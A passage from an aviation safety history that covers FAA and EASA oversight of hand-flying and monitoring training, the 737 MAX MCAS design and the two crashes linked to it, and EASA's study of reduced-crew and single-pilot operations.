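Europe also has binding rules on upset training, and they go further by requiring instruction in a real aeroplane. Since December 2019, new pilots in the European Union have had to take an advanced course with at least three hours of instruction in the air before they train on their first airliner. Flying produces the forces and some of the fear that a simulator can't. But a small training aircraft handles very differently from a jet, so pilots still need the simulator to learn how an airliner behaves.

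### The auditors' visits

While airlines were waiting for the 2019 deadline, two senior members of Congress asked for an audit of how well the FAA oversaw training in automation and hand flying. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published its findings in January 2016. Its auditors picked nine of 81 airlines at random, from United to the small charter company Kalitta Charters II, and interviewed their managers, most of their pilot groups and the FAA offices that supervised them.

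The audit found that two of nine airlines discouraged hand flying and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. It found no industry-wide data behind the FAA's estimate of 90% automation. With so small a sample, either result could plausibly represent anywhere from about 3% to 60% of US airlines. The count also gives a charter company the same weight as United, so it doesn't show what share of pilots was affected. The audit is more useful as evidence that the FAA wasn't collecting the data it would have needed to correct the figure.

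The auditors obtained 19 simulator training plans for pilots new to an aircraft, and only five specifically mentioned monitoring. Eight of the nine airlines covered monitoring in crew resource management, a general course on leadership, communication and decisions in the cockpit. A plan that does not mention monitoring may still include some, so the count does not measure how well pilots monitored. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they could listen for the required callouts but did not know how else to judge whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft.

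None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programs stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. One airline emphasised hand flying for first officers, while another encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator. By contrast, Airbus had announced in 2014 that pilots learning to fly its new A350 would spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before learning to use the automation.

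The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring, and that it set standards for deciding whether pilots got enough training in hand flying. In its reply, printed with the audit, the FAA accepted only part of the recommendation on monitoring. It said it would describe the monitoring pilot's duties by January 2017, but it did "not concur with the development of metrics as the basis for training" and gave no reason.

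The refusal was reasonable in some respects, because good monitoring leaves little trace when nothing goes wrong, and pilots monitor more closely than usual when they know an examiner is grading them. But Mosier and colleagues had already measured monitoring by planting errors in a simulator, and the auditors suggested something similar. An airline could do this in ordinary recurrent training. The scores would somewhat overstate how well pilots usually monitor, but they would still show whether a new training method worked better than the old one.

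The FAA accepted the recommendation on hand flying and said its 2013 rule already met it. The auditors replied that the agency had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough, and they left both recommendations "open and unresolved". It is unclear how the FAA and the auditors eventually settled them. The Inspector General's web summary of *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, archived in December 2020, still has the original request for clarification and records no closure. That wording dates from 2016, so it does not show that the recommendations were still open in 2020.

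### Encouragement without a quota

The FAA strengthened its advice in another safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which advised airlines to permit and encourage hand flying on ordinary flights. Pilots should at least periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. They should also practise with different combinations of equipment, such as the autopilot off with the autothrottle on, or everything off including the flight director. The captain would decide each time, after considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

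The alert also advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never hand-flying at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. Like Gillen's survey, a quota that counts only hours would not distinguish raw-data flying from following a flight director.

US airline pilots already have one kind of quota, since they must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days. They can do these in a simulator. European pilots have a similar requirement. The rule sets no amount of hand flying after takeoff or before landing, and three landings is a low minimum. The long-haul first officers whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested averaged about seven landings in 90 days, and long-haul pilots in that study still flew less precisely than short-haul pilots.

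The research does not show what a better minimum would be. Ebbatson linked recent practice to steadier flying but found no threshold number of approaches below which performance dropped sharply. The FAA was right that nobody had evidence for ten hours a month. But nobody has exact evidence for three landings in 90 days either, and regulators enforce that rule, so the lack of such evidence is not enough reason to reject every minimum. An airline could start with a modest minimum, such as one raw-data approach a month in good weather, and compare its pilots' flying before and after.

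In 2020 the FAA announced a survey asking airlines' heads of operations and training what they had done about the 2017 alert. The agency would have learned what the airlines' policies were, but it would have needed flight data to learn how much pilots flew by hand.

### From automation policy to flightpath management

By then, many airlines had written an "automation policy", a document telling pilots when to use the autopilot, autothrottle and FMS. A committee that advises the FAA on training, made up of airlines, unions and other organisations, found that these policies varied widely, even among airlines that had started from the same manufacturer's procedures. Some policies gave detailed instructions, while others listed a few levels of automation and let the crew choose. Airlines with several aircraft types often wrote one policy for all of them, and so left out equipment that only some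 of the aircraft had.

The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee's more basic objection was to the idea of an automation policy. In its 2016 recommendation, *Flight Path Management Philosophy, Policy, and Procedures*, the committee argued that a policy dealing only with automation can make the equipment seem responsible for the aircraft's path. It wanted airlines to start with the path instead, making each pilot responsible for knowing where the aircraft was and where it should be going, and for being able to fly it there by hand. The autopilot would be one of several tools for controlling the path. The committee also wanted policies to back pilots who refused complicated clearances from air traffic control, because pilots naturally tend to accept them.

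The FAA adopted this approach in its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (November 2022). *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a paper the United States presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, traces the circular back through the PARC/CAST report of 2013 to the FAA's report of 1996. The final text came nine years after the working group's recommendation.

The circular is not legally binding. Regulations require airlines to train their pilots in hand flying, automation, monitoring and the control of speed and height, and the circular describes one acceptable way to do it. But no regulation requires hand flying on ordinary flights, which the circular recommends in almost the same words as the 2017 alert. It also advises airlines not to be too strict in requiring automation, because that may weaken pilots' manual skills. The FAA still listed the circular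 as active in early 2026.

Its most practical change to airline policy concerns levels of automation, the idea that Vanderburgh had made popular. The FAA now thinks the levels are too simple, because pilots can switch the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on and off separately. It wants airlines to speak of levels only when everything is on or everything is off. On Asiana 214, for example, the pilot had stepped down a level by disconnecting the autopilot, but the danger came from the autothrottle, which was still connected.

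In training, the FAA wants airlines to test hand flying in less predictable ways. Pilots know an examiner will ask for a hand-flown approach on one engine, and they prepare for it. The circular suggests a visual approach that starts 20 miles out, with the flight director and autothrust off and no guidance from air traffic control. The pilot must plan the descent, manage the speed and talk to the controller while flying. An examiner who watches only the last few miles, with the aircraft already lined up and its flaps and landing gear down, learns much less. This fits what Casner and colleagues found in their 747 pilots, who handled the controls fairly well but lost track of the navigation.

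### Monitoring and taking over

The circular goes much further on monitoring than the 2003 change of job title did. It asks airlines to write down each pilot's duties. The pilot flying keeps monitoring the flight path even when the autopilot is on, and hands over control before doing anything distracting. Under that procedure, one of the pilots on Eastern 401 would have watched the altitude while the other worked on the light bulb.

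It also asks airlines to remove tasks that get in the way. One airline required an announcement to passengers whenever the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, a height at which controllers often give crews a new frequency and altitude. The airline dropped the announcement after realising that it took a pilot's attention at the wrong moment.

To catch errors in the FMS, the FAA recommends "reasonableness checks", quick estimates of whether a number makes sense. It cites an IATA sample of data-entry and similar errors in which pilots failed to notice 44%. The pilots' old rule of thumb for descents is one such check, so pilots who follow the circular again do some of the mental arithmetic that the computer had taken over.

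Under the guidance on intervening, the monitoring pilot first calls out the deviation, for example "one dot high". If the other pilot does not respond to two such calls, the monitoring pilot says "I have control" and breaks off the approach. For a normal exchange of control, the FAA recommends three spoken steps so that both pilots know who is flying, whereas the Air France co-pilots had taken control from each other without announcing it.

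Pilots should treat the automation in much the same way. In one of the circular's examples, a pilot changes the route in the FMS and expects a right turn, but the aircraft rolls left and starts to pitch up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies back to the intended path. The crew at Cali reacted far more slowly to a similar wrong turn. In another example, the automatic guidance switches to an escape from wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), and the pilot decides not to interfere. Pilots therefore still have to understand the automation well enough to tell these situations apart.

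All this partly meets what the auditors asked for in 2016. It tells instructors to assess monitoring and gives airlines specific behaviour to look for. It still contains no common measure that the FAA could use to compare airlines or to find out whether monitoring is improving.

### Why airlines still prefer the autopilot

Meanwhile, air traffic systems have come to depend more on automation. Aircraft once followed routes between radio beacons on the ground. With area navigation, they use satellite signals to fly almost any path, and the most demanding procedures add a monitor that warns the crew if the aircraft may not be following the path accurately enough. Controllers can place routes closer together, and airlines can save fuel and reach airports surrounded by high ground. By the time of the 2016 audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 such procedures. Seven of the ten busiest US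 airports significantly increased their use of area-navigation arrivals between 2010 and 2013. The auditors expected pilots to have even fewer opportunities to fly by hand in the future.

The 1,000-foot vertical separation at cruising height requires an autopilot, which limits manual flying there. Controllers used to keep aircraft at these heights 2,000 feet apart, and the closer spacing makes room for more flights at efficient heights. In Casner's experiment, a pilot could stray 300 feet before the researchers counted an error. If two aircraft 1,000 feet apart each strayed that far towards the other, only 400 feet would remain between them, compared with 1,400 under the old spacing. The autopilot makes such deviations much less likely, so the rule that requires it is sound, even though it gives pilots less practice.

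At lower altitudes, where hand flying is usually legal, an airline has to weigh the risk of practice against the risk of too little practice. An error during practice could harm the passengers on that flight or lead to an abandoned approach. Too little practice could harm passengers on a later flight if the automation fails and the crew can't cope. Errors during practice appear in the airline's own data within days, but the harm from too little practice may not show up for decades, and the airline can't easily estimate that risk. Managers who look only at the data they have will tend to prefer the autopilot, even if more practice would be safer in the long run.

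European regulators share some of the airlines' caution. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its advice, first issued in 2013. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to include hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. EASA notes that the American circular suggests extensive hand flying, and says airlines should first assess carefully when pilots can practise. It also asks them to use recorded flight data to watch for a loss of precision. The bulletin is not mandatory, and EASA did not think the problem serious enough for a binding directive.

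Requiring every airline to have an automation policy helps restore manual flying only if a regulator also reviews the policy's content. In the Inspector General's survey for the 2022 report on international training, 22 of the 29 countries that replied required airlines to have such a policy, while the United States did not. But a policy can also instruct pilots to leave the autopilot on. Asiana's, for example, called for maximum use of automation.

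### What has changed

The most recent information on airline practice comes from EASA's bulletin and a small industry survey. EASA reported in 2025 that policies in Europe still ranged from using full automation at all times except takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation below a certain height whenever they could. The auditors found an equally wide range in the United States a decade earlier.

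International Development of Technology, a consultancy, conducted the survey by questioning training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines around the world. Its president, Sunjoo Advani, presented the results in a talk prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of respondents admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Most wanted more practice on ordinary flights, though they disagreed about making it compulsory. All the European airlines said they trained hand flying both in simulators and on the line. That is hard to reconcile with EASA's account of airlines that require full automation, unless those airlines were not in the sample or the managers described their own practice too favorably.

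The respondents' comments reveal a problem with EASA's advice. Some said that pilots avoid hand flying because the airline's data monitoring will flag them if they exceed the limits. An airline needs this data to see whether practice makes its pilots more or less precise. But if pilots fear that the data will count against them, those who need practice most have the most reason to avoid it. An airline could tell its pilots that it won't hold small deviations during declared practice against them, and it could study the results anonymously.

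Halldale also describes an analysis of one airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Advani added that a senior examiner had struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, in which the computers no longer smooth the pilot's inputs. These reports justify further study, but they do not support the headline's word "crisis" because they concern one airline and a few observed pilots, with no earlier measurements for comparison. Direct law is also so rare that difficulty with it may reveal little about ordinary hand flying.

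Accident rates can't show whether the new training works. The FAA's 11 accidents in 22 years average one every two years. If the rule prevented half of them, the rate would fall to one every four years, and it would take decades to distinguish that change from chance. Fatal loss of control has become extremely rare on the newest generation of airliners, as the Airbus figures to 2025 show, but it was already falling before 2019, and better aircraft explain much of the fall. Simulator tests could give an answer much sooner. If airlines had tested a sample of pilots with an unexpected stall before 2019 and again a few years later, they would know by now whether the training had improved their responses.

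The lack of figures on hand flying itself is harder to excuse. Modern airliners record when the autopilot is on, so an airline can work out without new equipment how much its pilots fly by hand, as two of the nine audited airlines had done. The FAA could ask airlines for yearly totals that don't name any pilot, and would then know whether its 2013 and 2017 alerts had made a difference.

The limited evidence suggests that the rules and guidance made little difference to how much pilots fly by hand. In the 2022 circular, nine years after its first alert, the FAA wrote that pilots on average still flew by hand for only a small part of the flight, usually just the takeoff and landing. Training has changed, as the law requires. American guidance has also shifted, from instructions on using the automation to instructions to stay in charge of the flight path by whatever means suits. No one has measured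 a reduction in how much pilots delegate to the automation on ordinary flights, and the spread of precision routes has encouraged more delegation. Regulators have tried to make pilots better at taking over from the automation while leaving it to fly most of the journey.

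## The 737 MAX and an automatic system pilots were not told about, 2011 to 2021

In May 2017 the first airline began flying Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down while a pilot was flying by hand. Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual in 2016, and advice on taking over from automation was of little use to pilots who did not know the system existed. MCAS played a central part in two crashes that together killed 346 people. Lion Air lost a MAX off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines lost another near Addis Ababa the following March.

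### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011, when Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient A320, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report puts heavy blame on both Boeing and the FAA, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and quotes many of them.

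The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise further at a high angle of attack. During a tight, high-speed turn required for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled, although the rules required a smooth response. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing added software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose.

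MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The first version activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near the stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser has less effect at lower speeds, so it has to move further to produce the same response. Boeing also had to drop the load factor condition, because an aircraft can approach a low-speed stall at a normal load factor.

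A single faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment, and CNN, cited by the committee, counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair or adjustment. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and with limited power, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the controls.

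On the MAX, pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. The pilot could halt and reverse it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only one degree of that, each cycle left the aircraft another 1.5 degrees out of trim. To keep it from restarting, the crew had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches between the seats, then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

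At Nagoya the pilots could have stopped the stabiliser by disconnecting the autopilot, but on the MAX the autopilot was already off. Boeing's preference for letting pilots override the 777's protections is therefore a poor guide to how MCAS worked. Pilots could override MCAS with the cutout switches, but they first had to recognise that the problem called for them.

### The four-second assumption

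Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the trim motor keeps running. Pilots train for this fault, and the FAA assumed in its guidance that they would recognise it and complete the response within four seconds. Boeing therefore did not rate an MCAS failure as dangerous enough to require a second sensor, and in effect relied on the pilot as the backup.

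Boeing had evidence that pilots might react too slowly to serve as the backup. In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing test pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with a runaway in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic" because the pilot could no longer control the aircraft's speed. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not react in time. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. No rule specifically required Boeing to report it.

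One of the two test pilots was much too slow. Two pilots are too few to show how often airline pilots would be slow, but a safety assessment that depends on quick action has to allow for slower pilots as well as typical ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots recognise and react to failures.

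The tests also made the fault easier to recognise than it would be in service. Besides triggering MCAS, a bad angle-of-attack reading can set off the stick shaker on one side, make the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree, light a warning about the feel of the controls and prevent the autopilot from engaging. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, criticised Boeing for not testing these effects together with an MCAS activation. In training, pilots usually face a runaway stabiliser without any other faults. Casner's 747 pilots had shown that a fault is much harder to deal with when nothing identifies it.

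Some Boeing engineers came close to finding the problem. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs, another engineer wrote that a pilot could fight it and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety matter. Participants in a meeting two days later concluded that no redesign was needed to deal with a faulty sensor.

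### A new function under an old name

The airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, because simulators were scarce and expensive. Even in January 2020, American Airlines had 4,200 pilots flying 737s and only one MAX simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably. With 34 aircraft delivered, 246 on order and options for 115 more, Southwest could eventually have claimed $395 million. In July 2014, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision, Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course.

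MCAS threatened that plan. Boeing meeting notes from June 2013 include a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The staff decided to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. The description was technically correct, and Boeing later pointed out that it had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and had called it new. But the notes show that the staff chose this wording partly to avoid cost.

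On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, saying that it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it, so the timing alone does not prove that he meant to deceive the FAA.

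The FAA was poorly placed to notice the change to MCAS. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees checked compliance on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but later delegated that too. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, and some had watched the expanded version in flight tests. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, so few people could see what the whole system might do. Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed function.

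Pilots do not need to know every line of software, and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, defended leaving MCAS out of the manual in similar terms. That reasoning can justify omitting some systems, but not MCAS, because Boeing relied on pilots to stop it if it went wrong. As Billings had argued, pilots can monitor only the automation they have been told about.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor's readings were much too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain reported several of the warnings to maintenance staff but did not mention the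 stick shaker or the switches.

The next morning the same aircraft took off as Flight 610 with a different crew. From the start, they had to deal with the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. According to Indonesia's final report, the captain repeatedly used the electric trim to bring the nose back up, while the first officer looked for a checklist. The captain then handed over control without explaining the corrections he had been making. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

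The flight supports both sides. The captain kept control for several minutes, so the aircraft was flyable, and the previous crew had shown that the cutout switches worked. But the previous crew had help from a third pilot, a position the Air Line Pilots Association had wanted to keep in 1981. Neither crew's manual described MCAS. In simulator tests after the crash, investigators found that two uncorrected activations made the column too heavy to move, so the pilots had little margin for a poor handover.

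Indonesia's investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to both the aircraft and people. According to Molloy's summary of their report in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing was the catalyst, but the accident also needed other factors, and the investigators listed nine contributing factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists inadequate pilot training alongside the design and the faulty sensor. The two pilots had more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s, so inexperience on the type is not a good explanation.

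### Ethiopian 302

A week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and pointed pilots to the runaway stabiliser checklist. The FAA made the instructions compulsory the next day. Neither document named MCAS, but Boeing did in a further message on 10 November. Airlines had to pass the instructions on to their pilots, but regulators did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. In January 2019 Boeing was still proposing that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it.

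On 10 March 2019, Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The captain had 103 hours on the MAX, and the first officer had 207 hours on 737s of any kind. According to data that Ethiopia's investigators published, the left angle-of-attack sensor failed just after takeoff and the stick shaker started. The captain managed to engage the autopilot for about half a minute. When it disconnected, with the flaps now up, MCAS pushed the nose down for about nine seconds.

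The captain trimmed part of the way back, and MCAS activated again. About 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for the cutout switches, and the crew used them. This was the right action, but Boeing had assumed crews would take it much sooner, and the aircraft was still far out of trim. The engines had stayed near takeoff thrust, and the speed passed the 737's maximum of 340 knots. The first officer reported that he could not trim by hand, probably because air loads on the tail made the trim wheel too stiff to turn.

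After more than two minutes of holding the nose up by force, the pilots apparently restored power to the electric trim, but they made only two brief nose-up inputs. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and blamed only Boeing. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the report's probable cause: repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The American and French investigators publicly disagreed, a split that AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) calls rare in an accident investigation. The NTSB (2022) released its comments itself because Ethiopia had left them out of the report.

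The American investigators accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected mainly that the report neglected the crew's performance. In comments that Aviation Week quotes, they argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in force at the time. The evidence for this is strong. If the pilots had reduced thrust and used the electric trim fully before cutting power to it, the aircraft would have been slower and nearly in trim. The NTSB also called Ethiopia's complaint about missing MCAS documentation misleading because, although the Lion Air crew had no such information, Boeing had sent it to every MAX operator four months before the Ethiopian crash.

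Ethiopia's investigators also blamed the sensor failure on an electrical fault in the aircraft, while the NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the sensor's vane off. The cause matters for judging how well Boeing built the aircraft, but the NTSB's finding does little to justify the design of MCAS. Bird strikes are a normal hazard, and on this aircraft a single strike could start a sequence that the crew had to stop by hand.

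### What competent crews could be expected to do

Better handling could probably have saved the aircraft on both flights, but the design could still have been unacceptable. While an investigator asks whether a particular crew could have recovered, a certification authority has to ask whether nearly every crew would, including tired crews and those who have never seen the fault. The FAA had already advised manufacturers not to rely on pilots having exceptional skill or strength.

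The NTSB examined three flights with a false MCAS activation: the two that crashed and a Lion Air flight the evening before the first crash. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. After Air France 447, investigators could cite 13 other crews who had coped with a similar failure. The only crew known to have coped with a false MCAS activation, on the earlier Lion Air flight, had help from a third pilot. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to reject the assumption that pilots would reliably act within seconds. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described a gap between the certification assumptions and what these crews faced.

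More practice at hand flying would have helped only partly. Pilots who were used to managing thrust and trim might have kept Flight 302 slower and made fuller corrections. But routine hand flying would not have taught pilots to recognize a false MCAS activation. To learn that, they needed an accurate manual and a simulator session in which all the warnings went off together.

### The corrected aircraft

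Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. The FAA was the last to do so, on 13 March 2019. In November 2020 it allowed the plane to fly again once airlines had installed new software and trained their pilots. European regulators followed in January 2021.

| | MCAS as certified in 2017 | MCAS from November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, compared with each other |
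| If a sensor is wrong | MCAS can activate | MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | Possible five seconds after the pilot stops trimming | One activation per high-angle event |
| Limit on movement | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no effective limit on the total | Pilots can always control pitch with the column alone |

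With only two sensors, the software cannot tell which one is wrong when they disagree, so it shuts MCAS down. MCAS is now fail-passive, in the terms used for early automatic landing systems. This is sensible because pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS, which improves handling in conditions that airline crews seldom meet. The design no longer depends on pilots reacting within seconds. Boeing also had to repair an alert that warns when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The alert had been inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet, and Boeing had known this since 2017.

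Every MAX pilot now has to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft. Boeing recommended this in January 2020, giving up one of the programme's main aims. The training covers false angle-of-attack readings, a runaway stabiliser and trimming by hand.

### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, directing the FAA to require manufacturers that make significant changes to an existing airliner to assess how failures affect the whole aircraft, using "realistic pilot response times". Manufacturers must update the assessment when the design changes again and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to reassess MCAS when it changed the system in March 2016, and share the basis for its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

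The act also requires manufacturers to disclose systems that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. It calls for airline pilots with varying levels of experience to help evaluate new aircraft, which is a better test of assumptions about ordinary crews than a trial with two company test pilots.

Congress soon relaxed another part of the law, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had introduced such a system on the 757 and 767 but never fitted one to the 737. When two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline, Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Pilots trained on one 737 can therefore expect the same kind of alerts on the next, but they still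 lack a system that sorts warnings by urgency.

Work on the provision on response times has moved more slowly. In August 2024 the FAA issued a revised rule on safety assessments for airliners, aimed largely at hidden faults that become dangerous when a second fault occurs. Neither the act nor the rule sets a specific response time in seconds. That is reasonable, since the time depends on the failure and on what else is happening in the cockpit, but it leaves the protection dependent on how manufacturers test their assumptions. The NTSB had asked for more robust ways to test them in 2019. It is unclear how far the FAA had put such methods into practice by 2026.

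## Attempts to reduce the crew to one pilot, 2021 to 2026

Boeing had relied on quick reactions from two pilots who were both awake and at the controls. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone in an airliner's cockpit for hours at a time while the other sleeps. They took the idea to EASA, and the European Union paid for a study under its 2021–2022 research programme. EASA published the main findings in June 2025.

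### Two proposals

EASA distinguishes extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) from single-pilot operations (SiPO). In eMCO, two pilots fly the takeoff, climb, descent and landing together but take turns to rest during the cruise. In SiPO, which EASA treats as a possible later step, one pilot flies the whole way. European rules allow neither as routine practice, because they require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

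On long flights, airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. With three pilots, each can rest for a third of the cruise. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots taking turns flying alone could each rest for up to half of the cruise, and the airline would save the third pilot's wages.

That saving depends on a change in the law. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic gain because they assumed that regulators would keep the current limits on how long a crew may work. But by their own definition, eMCO is meant to let two pilots cover a longer flight. An airline would have little reason to adopt it under the current limits, so their estimate does not measure its value under new ones.

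The manufacturers argue that modern airliners already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long periods of cruise safely. The second pilot would rest on board, and the pilot at the controls could end the rest period whenever the workload became too high. There is a precedent in controlled rest, which allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Airbus presented eMCO in December 2022 as an ambition for long-haul flights. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists the presentation's seven design aims, which include managing drowsiness, reducing workload, giving more help with failures and allowing a safe lavatory break.

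### What the second pilot does in cruise

Dutch and German aerospace research centres led the study for EASA. They first described how two pilots handle about 25 situations, from a change of altitude to a fire, and then asked what would change if one of them were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in simulators. The A350 experiment covered normal flight and failures, and the A320 experiment covered sleep, fatigue and boredom. A rest period lasted 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needed to wake up, recover and get a briefing.

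An airline pilot seldom collapses without warning, and in cruise the autopilot would go on flying the aircraft, but somebody still has to notice that the pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to spot a simulated subtle incapacitation in a colleague, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match this. Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, but sunglasses or changing light may prevent this. A button that the pilot has to press regularly, like the ones in train cabs, could interfere with other work. Cargo flights have no cabin crew, and on passenger flights a flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would take seven or eight minutes on average to find an unconscious pilot, about five times as long as a colleague takes.

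A lone pilot is more likely to doze off than to collapse. In the A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They were also bored, although they rated their workload as comfortable. Few crews took part. Tired pilots doze off in two-pilot cockpits too, but there a colleague can see it happen.

Waking the resting pilot does not immediately restore a two-pilot crew. People who have just woken think less clearly for a while, an effect called sleep inertia. Earlier research found that it can last up to 35 minutes. In the A320 experiment, crews who had cut a rest period short dealt with an engine fire as well as other crews did. But the fire was not the reason for ending the rest, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when it started, though for less than three minutes. The crews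 also said they found it hard to work as a team again.

The experimental procedure required the waking pilot to wait before taking part, and most crews had trouble following it. Pilots thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to sit and watch during an emergency. The law supports their objection, since a pilot in command has final authority even just after waking. Rutten and colleagues still wanted newly woken pilots kept out of decisions at first, but expected many to ignore such a rule.

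Some emergencies would be over before a resting second pilot could help. On Air France 447, the captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft had already stalled. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves a person 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether a pilot could do this.

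In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. One mistake is little evidence of how often lone pilots err, and two-pilot crews also miss many errors, as the NTSB's review of 37 accidents showed. But a pilot who checks his or her own decision may well repeat the reasoning that led to it.

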